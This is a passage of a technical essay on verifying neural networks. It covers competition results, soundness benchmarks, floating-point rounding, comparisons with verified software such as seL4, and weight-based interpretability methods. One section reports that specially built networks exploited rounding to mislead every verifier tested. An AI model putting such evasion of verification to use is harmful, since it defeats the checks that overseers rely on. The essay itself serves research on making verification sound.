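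SobolBox, an entry from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, runs the network on many well-spread inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developers describe such answers as high-confidence but unsound. By the earlier definitions, it is a tester rather than a sound verifier, although the competition table includes its correct answers in the same column as proofs.

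In 2026, the organisers attributed 955 wrong answers to a verifier called Agate, 94 to NeuralSAT, 58 to nnenum and one to α,β-CROWN. Some of these were missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate's developer says a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

A false proof is discovered only if somebody finds a counterexample, so the true number of false proofs may be higher. Two benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find. In 2025 all its instances had a counterexample, so a verifier that claimed a proof on any of them probably had a bug. SAT ReLU consists of 3-SAT formulas written as networks, much like the earlier example but with up to 100 variables. It has 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known in advance.

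The need for such checks will probably grow as AI systems write more of the verifiers. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 solved instances. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic. The organisers recorded no wrong answers for it, a better result than most of its competitors had, but this is again only evidence from tests. Ladner and colleagues have a stronger safeguard as a long-term goal. They want to require every verifier to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Users would then have to trust only the checker. The proof files could be very large, since some compliant networks may have no short proof.

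### What the specifications cover

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 numbers in each input. Some of its 18 specifications let only one pixel change, while others let every pixel change. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 points across 24 benchmarks, each worth at most 100. It could have earned at most 2,300 points from the other 23 benchmarks, so it must have solved at least one VGG16 instance, either by a proof or by a counterexample.

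For networks with this many inputs, the specifications are local: each covers small changes to one image. A proof that VGG16 keeps its label under small changes to one photograph proves nothing about other photographs. In MetaRoom, a benchmark for robot vision, the permitted change can be as small as a camera movement of a hundredth of a millimetre.

When a network has few inputs, verifiers can cover much larger sets of input values. The ACAS Xu properties apply to whole ranges of positions and speeds. In another benchmark, networks predict where a database has stored an item, and the specifications limit the prediction error over whole intervals of inputs.

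The cGAN benchmark uses five numbers to describe a large set of images. A generator network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and produces a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the distance given to the generator. This partly avoids the problem that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a vehicle 20 metres away, because the generator supplies the definition. A proof covers every picture the generator can produce within the chosen input ranges, but real roads may produce pictures outside that set.

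Specifications that compare two runs of a network, such as "a larger input never gives a smaller output", have also been difficult to state. Until 2026, the competition's specification language could describe only one run of one network, so researchers had to build any comparison into the network itself. A new version, VNN-LIB 2.0, can refer to several runs and several networks.

### Controllers in a loop

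ACAS Xu proofs cover only one forward pass, so they do not establish that two aircraft will stay apart. Each advisory changes where the aircraft will be when the network runs again. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, covers such closed loops, in which a network controls a system and then reacts to the result. VNN-COMP also includes some closed-loop problems that researchers have converted into questions about a single step.

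Cersyve, one of these benchmarks, combines a controller, a description of how the controlled system moves, and a learned "certificate" that marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that, throughout the allowed range, no marked state breaks the safety rule and the system always moves from a marked state to another marked state. If both hold, it follows by induction that a system that starts in a marked state will stay safe for any number of steps. Three verifiers solved all 12 instances, with six proofs and six counterexamples.

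A proof about a bounded calculation can therefore guarantee something about a loop that runs forever, and in principle this includes a language model's generation loop. That would require a precise safety rule for texts, a certificate that marks some texts as safe, and a proof that the model never moves from a marked text to an unmarked one. The systems in Cersyve have two to six numbers in their state, whereas a language model's state is the whole content of its context window.

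Whether a proof applies to a physical system depends on how well the equations describe that system. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, a network steers a small drone in two dimensions, and the goal is to prove that the drone always settles into a stable position by showing that a quantity resembling energy falls at every step. But the benchmark, which has only 275 parameters in all, represents the drone by a second network trained to approximate the drone's physics. The proof applies to that approximation, so a wind that the training data did not include could still upset a real drone.

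### Transformers and language

The competition has a benchmark of two vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Because transformers are difficult to verify, the α,β-CROWN team made both very small, with two or three layers and between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. They classify about 60% of test images correctly. The team also replaced layer normalisation, a standard transformer component that rescales values according to the current input, with a fixed rescaling.

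The specifications allow each colour value to change by 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN's totals across the competition imply that it solved at least 82 of the 200 instances. Nearly all of these must be proofs, because its developers had removed most images for which a thorough search found a counterexample.

Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU layer. A ReLU layer multiplies uncertain values by fixed weights, but attention also multiplies uncertain values by each other and applies softmax. If a verifier tracks only the range of each value, and two values each lie between −1 and 1, it has to allow their product to be anything from −1 to 1, even when the two values are always equal and the product can't be negative. Linear relaxation can recover some of the lost information, but it needs more complicated bounds than the two straight lines that are enough for ReLU.

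SafeNLP is the benchmark closest to language models. It comes from two safety problems: recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and recognising medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is reduced to 30, and a small network with 128 hidden units sorts the sentence into one of two classes. Each specification uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the reduced lists for many variants of a sentence with the same meaning. The verifier must prove that the small network puts every point in the box into the right class.

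This proof covers only the small network, not the language model that produces the numbers, and a rephrased question may fall outside the box. The box may also contain points that correspond to no sentence, so a verifier can reject a classifier because of an input that no user could type. SafeNLP suggests using verified networks as filters in front of larger systems, which seems reasonable as long as nobody mistakes a proof about the filter for a proof about the whole system.

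The leading developers no longer publish the sizes of their models, but the model that Schuurmans used in 2023 has 540 billion parameters, about 3,900 times as many as VGG16 and about 7 million times as many as the vision transformers. At 16 bits each, those parameters take up 1,080 gigabytes, while the graphics processor that most teams used in the competition has 24 gigabytes of memory. A developer could use much better hardware and run a verifier for far longer than the competition allows. More hardware would help with the memory, but it would help much less with the number of branches, which can double with every additional unit. A 2026 preprint, *ZonoGPT*, works towards zonotope methods for large GPT models, but nobody in the competition has verified a complete language model of any size.

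### Real numbers and computer numbers

The calculations so far treat the network as a function of real numbers, with unlimited digits. A deployed network uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after each operation. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of the additions. With 64-bit numbers, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 needs one more binary digit than is available and rounds to 2^53. Calculating 2^53 − 2^53 first and then adding 1 gives 1.

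The number format also matters. 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit floating point but 1 in 64-bit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, even 256 + 1 rounds to 256, although hardware usually computes long sums at higher precision.

A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and a graphics processor divides each sum among many units that work at the same time. The order in which it combines their results may depend on the hardware and software, and sometimes changes between runs. A deployed network can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input. In a language model, a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the generation loop picks, and everything after that token may then be different.

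For this reason, Szász and colleagues distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output of the ideal network, which calculates with real numbers. It is practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network could produce, given its number format, hardware, software and possible orders of addition. The paper proves that theoretical soundness does not guarantee practical soundness.

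The sum above shows the difference. A careful interval calculation that follows the order 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1 as both the lower and upper bound. This is correct for real numbers, but a deployed system that adds in the other order produces 0. Many verifiers round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, which protects the proof about the ideal network from errors in the verifier's own arithmetic but does not remove this mismatch. Running the verifier with unlimited digits would not remove it either, because the proof would still be about the ideal network.

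Specially built networks misled every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested. This matters most when the person who supplies a network has a reason to deceive the person who verifies it. The result does not imply that existing proofs about ordinary trained networks are false, because nobody built those networks to exploit rounding, and rounding errors are usually very small compared with the margins in a specification.

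Small differences can still change a verdict when an output lies almost exactly on the limit. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples in 2025 that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored the competition twice. They counted 62 wrong answers in the regular track when a counterexample had to violate the specification exactly on the organisers' machine, and 495 when it could miss by up to a millionth. Most of the increase came from SobolBox, whose count of correct "property holds" answers fell from 1,122 to 740.

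With a tolerance, one verifier could correctly prove a property while another produced an acceptable counterexample, because a network whose output stays just below a limit meets the specification but fails the relaxed version. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses by no more than 0.0001 still earns points, but only one that violates the specification exactly can overturn another verifier's proof. The organisers run all counterexamples with fixed versions of the same software. They acknowledge that this makes borderline verdicts reproducible, but not necessarily true on every computer.

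A verifier could allow for rounding by widening its bounds. A standard limit on the total rounding error in a sum of n numbers holds for every order of addition. A verifier that knew the deployed number format could use this limit to add a margin at each layer, but each margin assumes the worst case, and the margins would accumulate in a deep network. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes considerably more computation than theoretical soundness.

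Fixed-point arithmetic is an alternative to floating-point arithmetic. It stores every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths, so additions are exact and give the same result in any order, provided that no total exceeds the largest number the format can hold. Rounding happens only at known points, such as after a multiplication, and by a limited amount that a verifier can include in its bounds. The developer would have to run the network in this format on every machine, because a proof about the fixed-point version does not automatically cover a floating-point copy with the same weights.

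## How do learned networks differ from hand-written programs for an analyst?

C is Turing-complete if we ignore limits on memory, so no algorithm can decide a non-trivial semantic property for every C program. Engineers have still proved such properties for particular C programs, including flight-control software and operating systems. Their proofs depend on what programmers know about their code and what they can change in it, and both are much more limited for a trained network.

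### Three proofs about programs

Astrée is a static analyser that Patrick Cousot's team in Paris began building in 2001. It uses abstract interpretation, which means running a program on whole sets of values at once. Bound propagation does this for networks, but programs also contain loops. Suppose a control program smooths a sensor's readings by repeating the step

s := 0.9s + u

where s starts at 0 and each reading u lies between −1 and 1. Bounding s one round at a time gives limits of 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and the program may run for hours. An analyser can instead guess a limit and check that the step preserves it. If s lies between −11 and 11, its next value is at most 0.9 × 11 + 1 = 10.9, which leaves 0.1 to spare for rounding errors. By symmetry it is at least −10.9, so s stays between −11 and 11 however long the program runs. Computer scientists call such a statement an invariant: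 it holds before the loop starts, and every round preserves it.

In November 2003, Astrée proved that the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has no run-time errors, such as divisions by zero or numbers too large for their format. The analysis of 132,000 lines of C took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC. An early version had raised about 1,200 false alarms on software of this kind. The team reduced them to 11, and then to none, by extending the analyser to handle the calculations in such software, including smoothing steps like the one above.

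seL4 is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system, which controls what memory each program may use. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia completed a proof that its C code does only what a formal specification allows, which is a much stronger property than the absence of run-time errors. People wrote the proof, and a program checked every step. Testing had found 16 faults in the code, and the work on the proof uncovered another 144. The team also made 54 changes to the code purely to make it easier to verify. The proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and about 600 lines of assembly code work correctly.

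CompCert, by Xavier Leroy, is a compiler that translates C into machine instructions. Leroy proved that the translation behaves as the original does for every well-defined program that CompCert accepts. The proof covers even programs whose behaviour nobody can predict, such as a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. Leroy did not need to know whether the search stops, because he only had to prove that the translation stops if and only if the original does. In 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and found errors in every compiler they tested. The errors in CompCert were only in parts that the proof did not cover.

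| Program | Size | What the proof establishes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| A340 flight control | 132,000 lines of C | No run-time errors | 80 minutes of computing, after two years of work on Astrée |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | The code does only what its specification allows | About 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof |
| CompCert (2009) | 42,000 lines, about three quarters of them proof | The translation behaves like the original | About 3 person-years |

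These results don't conflict with Rice's theorem, because Astrée can raise false alarms and the other two proofs each concern a single program that its developers wrote with a proof in mind.

### What makes a network easier

A network's forward pass always ends because it has no recursion and no loop that could run forever, whereas termination of a hand-written program has to be proved. Termination is one of six properties in the C section of SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) gives the latest results. The best tool, PROTON, solved 1,780 of the 2,146 termination tasks (83%) and raised one false alarm. Although the halting problem is undecidable, a tool that may answer "unknown" can settle most of the tasks in a collection like this one.

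A network also has no pointers. In C, a pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. If a program stores 1 at the address in p and then stores 2 at the address in q, the location p points to holds 2 if the addresses are the same and 1 if they differ. Whether they are the same may depend on code thousands of lines earlier. In a network's arithmetic, every value has one name, and nothing overwrites it. Many of the invariants in the seL4 proof concern pointers, such as the rule that each one leads to an object of the right type, and a proof about a network needs no equivalent.

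Networks also use few kinds of operation, mainly weighted sums, simple functions such as ReLU and, in transformers, softmax and products. Once researchers have found good bounds for each operation, a verifier can in principle handle any network that uses only these. Because a network's output usually changes gradually with its input, a verifier can also search for a counterexample by following the gradient towards a forbidden output. Hand-written programs often change behaviour abruptly, so an input that nearly triggers a fault may not help the verifier find one that does.

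These advantages help explain how dedicated network verifiers can work without human help on networks with thousands of ReLUs. But each ReLU is also a small "if" statement, and a network has many that affect one another.

Software verifiers usually make a program easier to analyze by slicing it, which means discarding the code that cannot affect the property being checked. If the property is that a counter never exceeds 100, the verifier can discard all the code that has no influence on the counter, which may be most of a large program. In a typical neural network, every unit in one layer feeds into every unit in the next, so nearly all the units may influence any given output, and slicing removes almost nothing.

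### Nobody wrote the weights

A programmer has reasons for writing code a certain way and leaves traces of them in names, comments, data types and the division into functions. The people who verified seL4 could ask its designers why a piece of code was safe and turn the answer into an invariant. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeuroCodeBench* that developers instead arrive at a neural network by long trial and error and stop when its predictions are good enough. The developers then know its test scores, but nobody knows why a particular weight is 0.97.

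The two small networks that compute the larger of two numbers illustrate the difference. In the exact network, each unit has a simple meaning, such as h₁, which is the amount, if any, by which x₁ exceeds x₂. Anyone who designs such a network by hand has these meanings in mind, and the proof follows directly from them. The network with weights such as 0.33 and 1.13 has no unit with such a simple meaning. When both inputs are positive and x₂ is the larger, the output should not depend on x₁, but h₁ contributes 0.0792x₁ and h₂ contributes −0.084x₁. The output is nearly right only because these two terms almost cancel. An analyst who studied h₁ alone would wrongly conclude that the output rises with x₁.

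In larger networks, one unit often serves several unrelated purposes. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A programmer would use separate variables for these, and an analyst cannot give the unit a name from which to predict how later layers use it. Researchers have tried to split such units, or the weights, into parts that each have a single meaning.

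The lack of meaningful parts also makes it harder to split a proof into separate steps. A program verifier can prove once that a function returns a sorted list, then use that fact without re-examining the function. CompCert translates in a series of passes, and Leroy could prove each pass correct separately because they all have the same clear requirement, to preserve the program's behaviour. A network has layers, but nobody can state what must be true of layer 17's output for layer 18 to work correctly. Bound propagation instead calculates a range of possible values at each layer, but these ranges become less precise from layer to layer.

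When a proof fails because of a fault in the code, a programmer can correct the faulty lines and keep most of the proof, but a network that violates its specification usually has no line to correct. More training may remove the violation, but it can change every weight, and verification then has to start again. The seL4 team's 54 changes for the sake of the proof also have no direct counterpart in a finished network, though developers can choose a design or training method that makes verification easier.

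Size makes this worse. The model that Schuurmans used has 540 billion parameters, while seL4 has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, though the ratio overstates the difference because a parameter is not comparable to a line of code and the same few operations handle all the parameters. The number of separate facts a proof would need matters more, and nobody knows that number for a large network. People could find the facts they needed for seL4 in about 20 person-years because the kernel's designers already knew most of the reasons it should work.

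### The missing specification

A sorting program can be specified with two short requirements: no item in the output is larger than the one after it, and the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Even a specification this short is easy to get wrong. Someone who forgot the second requirement would certify a program that always returns an empty list. Together, the two requirements determine which outputs are correct for every possible input, without describing how to sort.

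A specification for a network usually requires that whenever the input belongs to one set, the output belongs to another. For a cat classifier, the obvious specification is that the output is "cat" if and only if the picture shows a cat. To prove this, an analyst needs a definition, in terms of pixels, of the set of pictures that show cats. The analyst could define them as the pictures that most people would say show a cat. That is precise enough for a test, in which people label a sample of pictures, but a proof can't use it because it contains no condition on the pixels. Another classifier could serve as the definition, but then someone would have to verify that classifier.

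Only partial specifications remain. A verifier might prove that the classifier gives a picture and its mirror image the same label, or that small changes to a particular photograph of a cat do not change its label. Both requirements are reasonable, but a classifier that labels every picture "cat" also meets them, so meeting them does not show that a classifier's labels are correct.

"Never deceive the user" is harder to specify, because whether a sentence deceives depends on more than its wording. "The shop is open" may be true at noon and false at midnight. A full definition would have to cover the facts about the shop and what the user comes to believe, neither of which is part of the network or necessarily of the prompt. It would probably also have to cover what the model represents as true, since we do not usually count honest mistakes as deception.

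In that case, deception depends on what a model represents internally as well as on its outputs, so it is not a semantic property. Two models could give identical outputs for every input while only one represents the shop internally as closed. Rice's theorem does not apply directly to a property that distinguishes between such models, but a verifier also cannot establish that property just by comparing inputs with outputs. An analyst would first need a reliable way to tell from a network's internals what it represents as true.

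Developers can replace the full requirement with a narrower one, such as that the model never answers "no" when a user asks whether it is a machine. Someone then has to define which texts count as that question, in every language and with every spelling mistake. A narrower definition makes the proof easier but leaves out more cases of deception.

A trained network often fails an exact specification. "The output equals the larger input" is as clear as the specification for sorting, and a two-line program can meet it, but the approximate network does not. An analyst therefore has to find a weaker specification that the network does meet, such as the earlier margin of 1 for inputs between 0 and 10, and decide whether that is good enough.

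### Software verifiers on network code

Once a developer converts a network to C, it is an ordinary program that C verification tools can examine. These tools can account for rounding, which most dedicated network verifiers ignore. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller result, but in 32-bit arithmetic SoftSign gives 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 for x ≈ 15.000003. The second denominator is just over 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers are twice as far apart as they are just below 16, and rounding increases it enough to make the result smaller.

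To test the tools, Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks. Each is a C program that accepts any input within stated limits, runs some network code and calls an error function if the result breaks the specification. The verifier must determine whether the program can ever reach that call. The tasks range from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The specification holds in 450 tasks and fails in 462. Manino and colleagues know most of these answers from the way they built the tasks, from counterexamples or from trying every possible input. They ran the 2024 versions of eight verifiers, with 15 minutes of processor time per task:

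| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier solved 11% of the tasks and gave a wrong answer on 3%, so 22% of all definite answers were wrong. Most of these were false alarms, but PeSCo issued ten false certificates. CBMC led, but 121 of the 426 violations it reported were false, and since about half of the tasks do contain a violation, some of its correct answers may be luck.

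Many false alarms have little to do with learning. They arise because C programs get functions such as the exponential from a standard library, and CBMC often has no description of what these functions compute. It then allows them to return almost any number, including ones that break the specification. When Manino and colleagues supplied C code for the library functions, CBMC's wrong answers fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5. But the tools then had more code to analyse, and the number of correct answers hardly changed. The added code also led CPAchecker, which had made no errors before, to give 17 wrong answers.

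Size matters more. The average verifier solved 42% of the tasks about a single layer with at most ten values, but less than 10% in every group of tasks about whole networks. ESBMC, the most successful of the tools that gave no wrong answers, solved 38 of the 711 whole-network tasks. In the group whose networks encode logic formulas, it solved all the tasks with five-variable formulas, which a person could settle by trying all 32 combinations of true and false. It solved four of those with eight variables and none with more.

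In another group, each network has a single input between −2 and 3 and approximates a polynomial. Manino and colleagues established the right answers by running every network on every 32-bit number in that range, about 2.1 billion of them. ESBMC solved only 6 of these 96 tasks, so exhaustive testing worked far better than reasoning about the code. Exhaustive testing would have been infeasible with two such inputs.

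Another 331 tasks come from VNN-COMP 2022, where dedicated network verifiers had already settled them for the ideal network that calculates with real numbers. CBMC solved 80, and the other seven tools solved none. So the difficulty comes less from the networks, which have at most 512 hidden units, than from methods that treat them as ordinary code and track every rounding. In 206 of 208 tasks with a known violation, a counterexample for the ideal network also worked in the C version. This small test suggests that rounding seldom changes the verdict on networks not designed to exploit it.

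The same tools do much better on the programs their developers built them for. SV-COMP 2026 included 36,402 tasks in C, again with 15 minutes each. CPAchecker solved 21,632, or 59%, with four false alarms and no false certificates. UAutomizer solved 16,550, or 45%, with seven false alarms and three false certificates, but it won overall because the scoring gives extra weight to proofs and to performance across all categories. In the earlier test on network code, each tool had solved 4%.

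Verification results differ greatly between kinds of program. According to SV-COMP (2026), CPAchecker earned 927 of the 929 available points on 597 programs from software product lines, which are families of similar programs. On 1,400 programs that use floating-point numbers, the best score was 1,009 out of 2,371. Floating-point arithmetic therefore seems to make programs harder to verify even without a network.

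Wrong answers can also come from faults in the verifiers, which are mostly unverified programs. Manino and colleagues, who help to develop ESBMC, ran its older versions on the new tasks. The 2022 version certified 234 programs that violate their specification because one of its proof methods was implemented incorrectly. This fault went unnoticed until the first NeuroCodeBench was released in 2023. The 2024 version made no errors. The 2025 version solved more tasks but made ten errors, and the 2026 version made none but solved only 114 tasks.

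### Most software is unverified too

Hardly any software has been verified to the standard of seL4, so comparing a language model with it may seem unfair. Nobody has proved that the Linux kernel, with its tens of millions of lines, works correctly, or written a complete specification for it. The same is true of web browsers and word processors. Beyer and Strejček conclude that even the best verifiers are far from solving all their benchmarks. On tasks from real systems, such as device drivers and command-line utilities, the winning verifier, Mopsa, solved 1,920 of 4,394. People rely on such software anyway, because it has been tested, reviewed and used for a long time.

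This objection is right that the absence of a proof does not by itself make networks worse than other software. But the SV-COMP tasks show how programmers manage without a full specification. Five of the six properties apply to almost any program, and nobody has to define what the program is for to check them: it should access memory correctly, release it at the end, avoid overflows, avoid conflicts between parallel threads, and terminate. Microsoft estimated in 2019 that about 70% of the security vulnerabilities it fixes each year are memory errors, so a proof that a browser has no such errors would be valuable even if nobody could specify what a browser should do.

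Checking for termination and memory errors is nearly useless for a network, because the arithmetic of a forward pass always terminates and cannot access memory incorrectly, whether the network gives good advice or dangerous advice. The C code or graphics software that runs the network can still contain such errors, so it makes sense to verify that code. But the failures people fear most from language models are in the content of the output. The closest thing to a general-purpose specification for networks is robustness to small changes in the input, which a network can satisfy by consistently giving the same wrong answer.

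Hand-written programs, even unverified ones, are also easier to investigate after a failure than learned networks. An engineer can often trace a crash to a few lines, see what the author intended and judge whether the same mistake occurs elsewhere. And because software consists of parts with defined connections, developers can verify a small part and use it to restrict the rest. The seL4 kernel is designed for this. It can run a large, unverified program, including one that runs a neural network, while preventing it from reading another program's memory. The proof then guarantees limits on which files and devices the network's output can reach, whatever the weights are, but it does not cover how that output affects a person who reads it.

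## What can be read from a network's weights without running it?

The seL4 proof holds whatever the weights are, so it gives no information about what a network will write. An analyst has to study the network itself to learn that. Mechanistic interpretability does this, but most of its methods examine a network while it runs.

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs all require running the network, because they need activations, the hidden values that researchers record while the network processes chosen inputs. A probe is a small classifier that uses the activations for a text to predict some fact about it, such as its language. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of patterns, called features, so that a few of them add up to roughly the activations for any one token. An attribution graph traces which features influenced which others on a particular prompt, as in the chain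 from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin".

These methods are therefore dynamic analysis. They can miss behaviour on inputs nobody tried, which is also the main weakness of testing. For example, all the hidden units switch off at (−5, −5) in the small network that approximately computes the larger of two numbers, but recordings made only on positive inputs would not show this. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) calls activation-based methods reactive, because analysts need to know which inputs to try before they can find a hidden behaviour.

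### Layers made of products

A ReLU layer is hard to read because the formula it applies depends on which units are on. A bilinear layer multiplies instead. Each of its hidden units computes two weighted sums of the inputs and takes their product:

h = (w · x)(v · x)

w · x means w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and v · x is defined the same way. Multiplying out the brackets gives one coefficient for each pair of inputs. Each output of the layer is a weighted sum of such units, so it has its own square table of coefficients, Q. The tables for all the outputs form a three-dimensional array, or tensor, which describes the layer completely.

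Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, an analyst can average the two matching cells and make Q symmetric. A standard theorem of linear algebra then provides perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …, each of length 1, and numbers λ₁, λ₂, … such that

output = λ₁(d₁ · x)² + λ₂(d₂ · x)² + …

The directions are the eigenvectors of Q and the numbers are its eigenvalues. No term mixes two directions, so the analyst can study them one at a time, starting with the largest eigenvalues. For a unit that computes x₁x₂, the eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the formula becomes

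x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If one input is 1 and the other 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, only the first term remains and the output is 1, so the unit works like a logical "and".

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks with one bilinear layer to recognise handwritten digits. Each digit has up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few have non-negligible eigenvalues, and keeping just a handful lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. Images of the eigenvectors show that the two most important ones for the digit 5 respond to its top stroke and the next two to its lower part. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors focus on stray pixels near the edge of the picture, a sign that the network had memorised accidental details of its training data. The researchers used these eigenvectors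 to design a pattern that makes the network misread digits. They designed it without running the network, but had to run the network to confirm that the pattern worked.

Pearce and colleagues tested weight analysis on a public challenge with a known answer. The organiser had trained a network to label images by a secret rule, and earlier solvers needed the training images and a hint to find it. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and found the rule in a single eigenvector, which showed that the network compares each image with a particular picture of a 1 and with its negative. They could not have done this with the original network, because its architecture was different.

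Their language example comes from a six-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. One of its features becomes active after words such as "not" and makes positive words more likely when the context would otherwise favour negative ones. The feature's table has a large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and a large negative one (−0.66). It behaves much like the product above, because the feature needs both a negation and a negative word. When the feature was active, its strength had a correlation of 0.66 with a formula that used only these two terms. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this example. Across three transformers with up to 16 layers, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65.

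The full eigenvector formula is exact, but dropping terms introduces error. For one layer, the analyst can bound this error. If every dropped eigenvalue is smaller than 0.01 in absolute value, the output changes by at most 0.01 times the squared length of x. Pearce and colleagues mention that such bounds might be provable, but they report correlations on sample text instead. The features they explain also come from sparse autoencoders, so in deeper models the method starts from recorded activations.

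Depth is a further obstacle, because two bilinear layers in a row produce products of four inputs, three produce products of eight, and so on. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, notes that the number of first-layer eigenvectors grows as the network's width raised to the number of layers. A four-layer network of width 768 would have about 350 billion.

Most deployed models have no bilinear layers, though they perform nearly as well as the usual layers. In ordinary transformers, researchers can still calculate from the weights how strongly one feature feeds into another in a later layer. *Circuit Insights* (2025) does this for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that responds to the word "all". Two of the feature's strongest connections also appeared in an attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The paper presents this as supporting evidence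 and does not claim that the connections matter in every context.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

Parameter decomposition can be applied to standard architectures. It splits a weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices. Each of these measures how far the input vector x points along one direction, v, and outputs another direction, u, scaled by that amount. Researchers hope that each rank-one matrix does one recognisable job and that any given token needs only a few of them.

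Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present the most developed version, called VPD. They write each matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

where uvᵀ is the matrix that turns x into (v · x)u, and Δ is whatever the components leave over. A second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1 for every component at every token. The method then multiplies each component by a factor m, which may take any value from g to 1, and checks whether the model still gives the same output. A component with importance 1 must stay as it is, while one with importance 0 may shrink or vanish. Training adjusts the components and the importance estimates together to minimise

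β₁ · (output change for the most damaging factors a search can find)
+ β₂ · (output change for random factors)
+ β₃ · (sum of all importances, each raised to a power p)
+ β₄ · (extra penalty for components that many tokens need)
+ β₅ · (size of Δ)

The β's set the balance between the terms. The first term is the main advance on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which tried only random removals. Without it, a decomposition could invent a separate component for every training text and mark only that component as important for that text. This would reproduce each output perfectly but reveal nothing about the network. Under VPD's rule, adding any combination of the other texts' components must not harm the output, and made-up components would harm it.

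Only the last term in this list depends on the weights alone. All the others are averages over sample text, and the importance estimates take recorded activations as their input. A two-by-two example shows why the method needs data. The matrix that leaves every input unchanged can be split into the sum of a part that copies x₁ and a part that copies x₂, or of a part that keeps the direction (1, 1) and a part that keeps (1, −1). If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs one part per input and the second needs two. The reverse is true if the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). The weights are the same in both cases, so only the inputs can determine which split is the natural one.

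Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available components ended up in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. The table shows how well the model predicts text when parts are missing. The last column shows what fraction of its original training the intact model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

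| Version of the model | Prediction error (loss) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components, without Δ | 2.72 | 82% |
| Less important components shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The components that remain are often easy to interpret. One in the second layer responds to "it", and another responds to words such as "and" and "or". For attention, multiplying the weights of two components shows how strongly they attract attention to a token at a given distance. One pair stood out at short distances in several attention heads, which suggested that the heads work together to attend to recent tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues call this calculation static, but it still relies on data to determine whether each component's typical activity is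 positive or negative.

Researchers tested readings of a network's weights by removing or editing components and running the model. In one case, they edited a component to make the model complete emoticons with an "o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects.

Removing components marked as unneeded can still damage the network's output. When the search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, the divergence between the original and altered outputs was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues think complete robustness may be too much to ask, since a search can exploit faint noise in parts that hardly matter, but they say their decomposition is less robust than they would like. A VPD component is therefore a hypothesis about how the network works. Its error is an average over sample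 texts and the removals tried, and nobody has shown an upper limit on that error for other texts.

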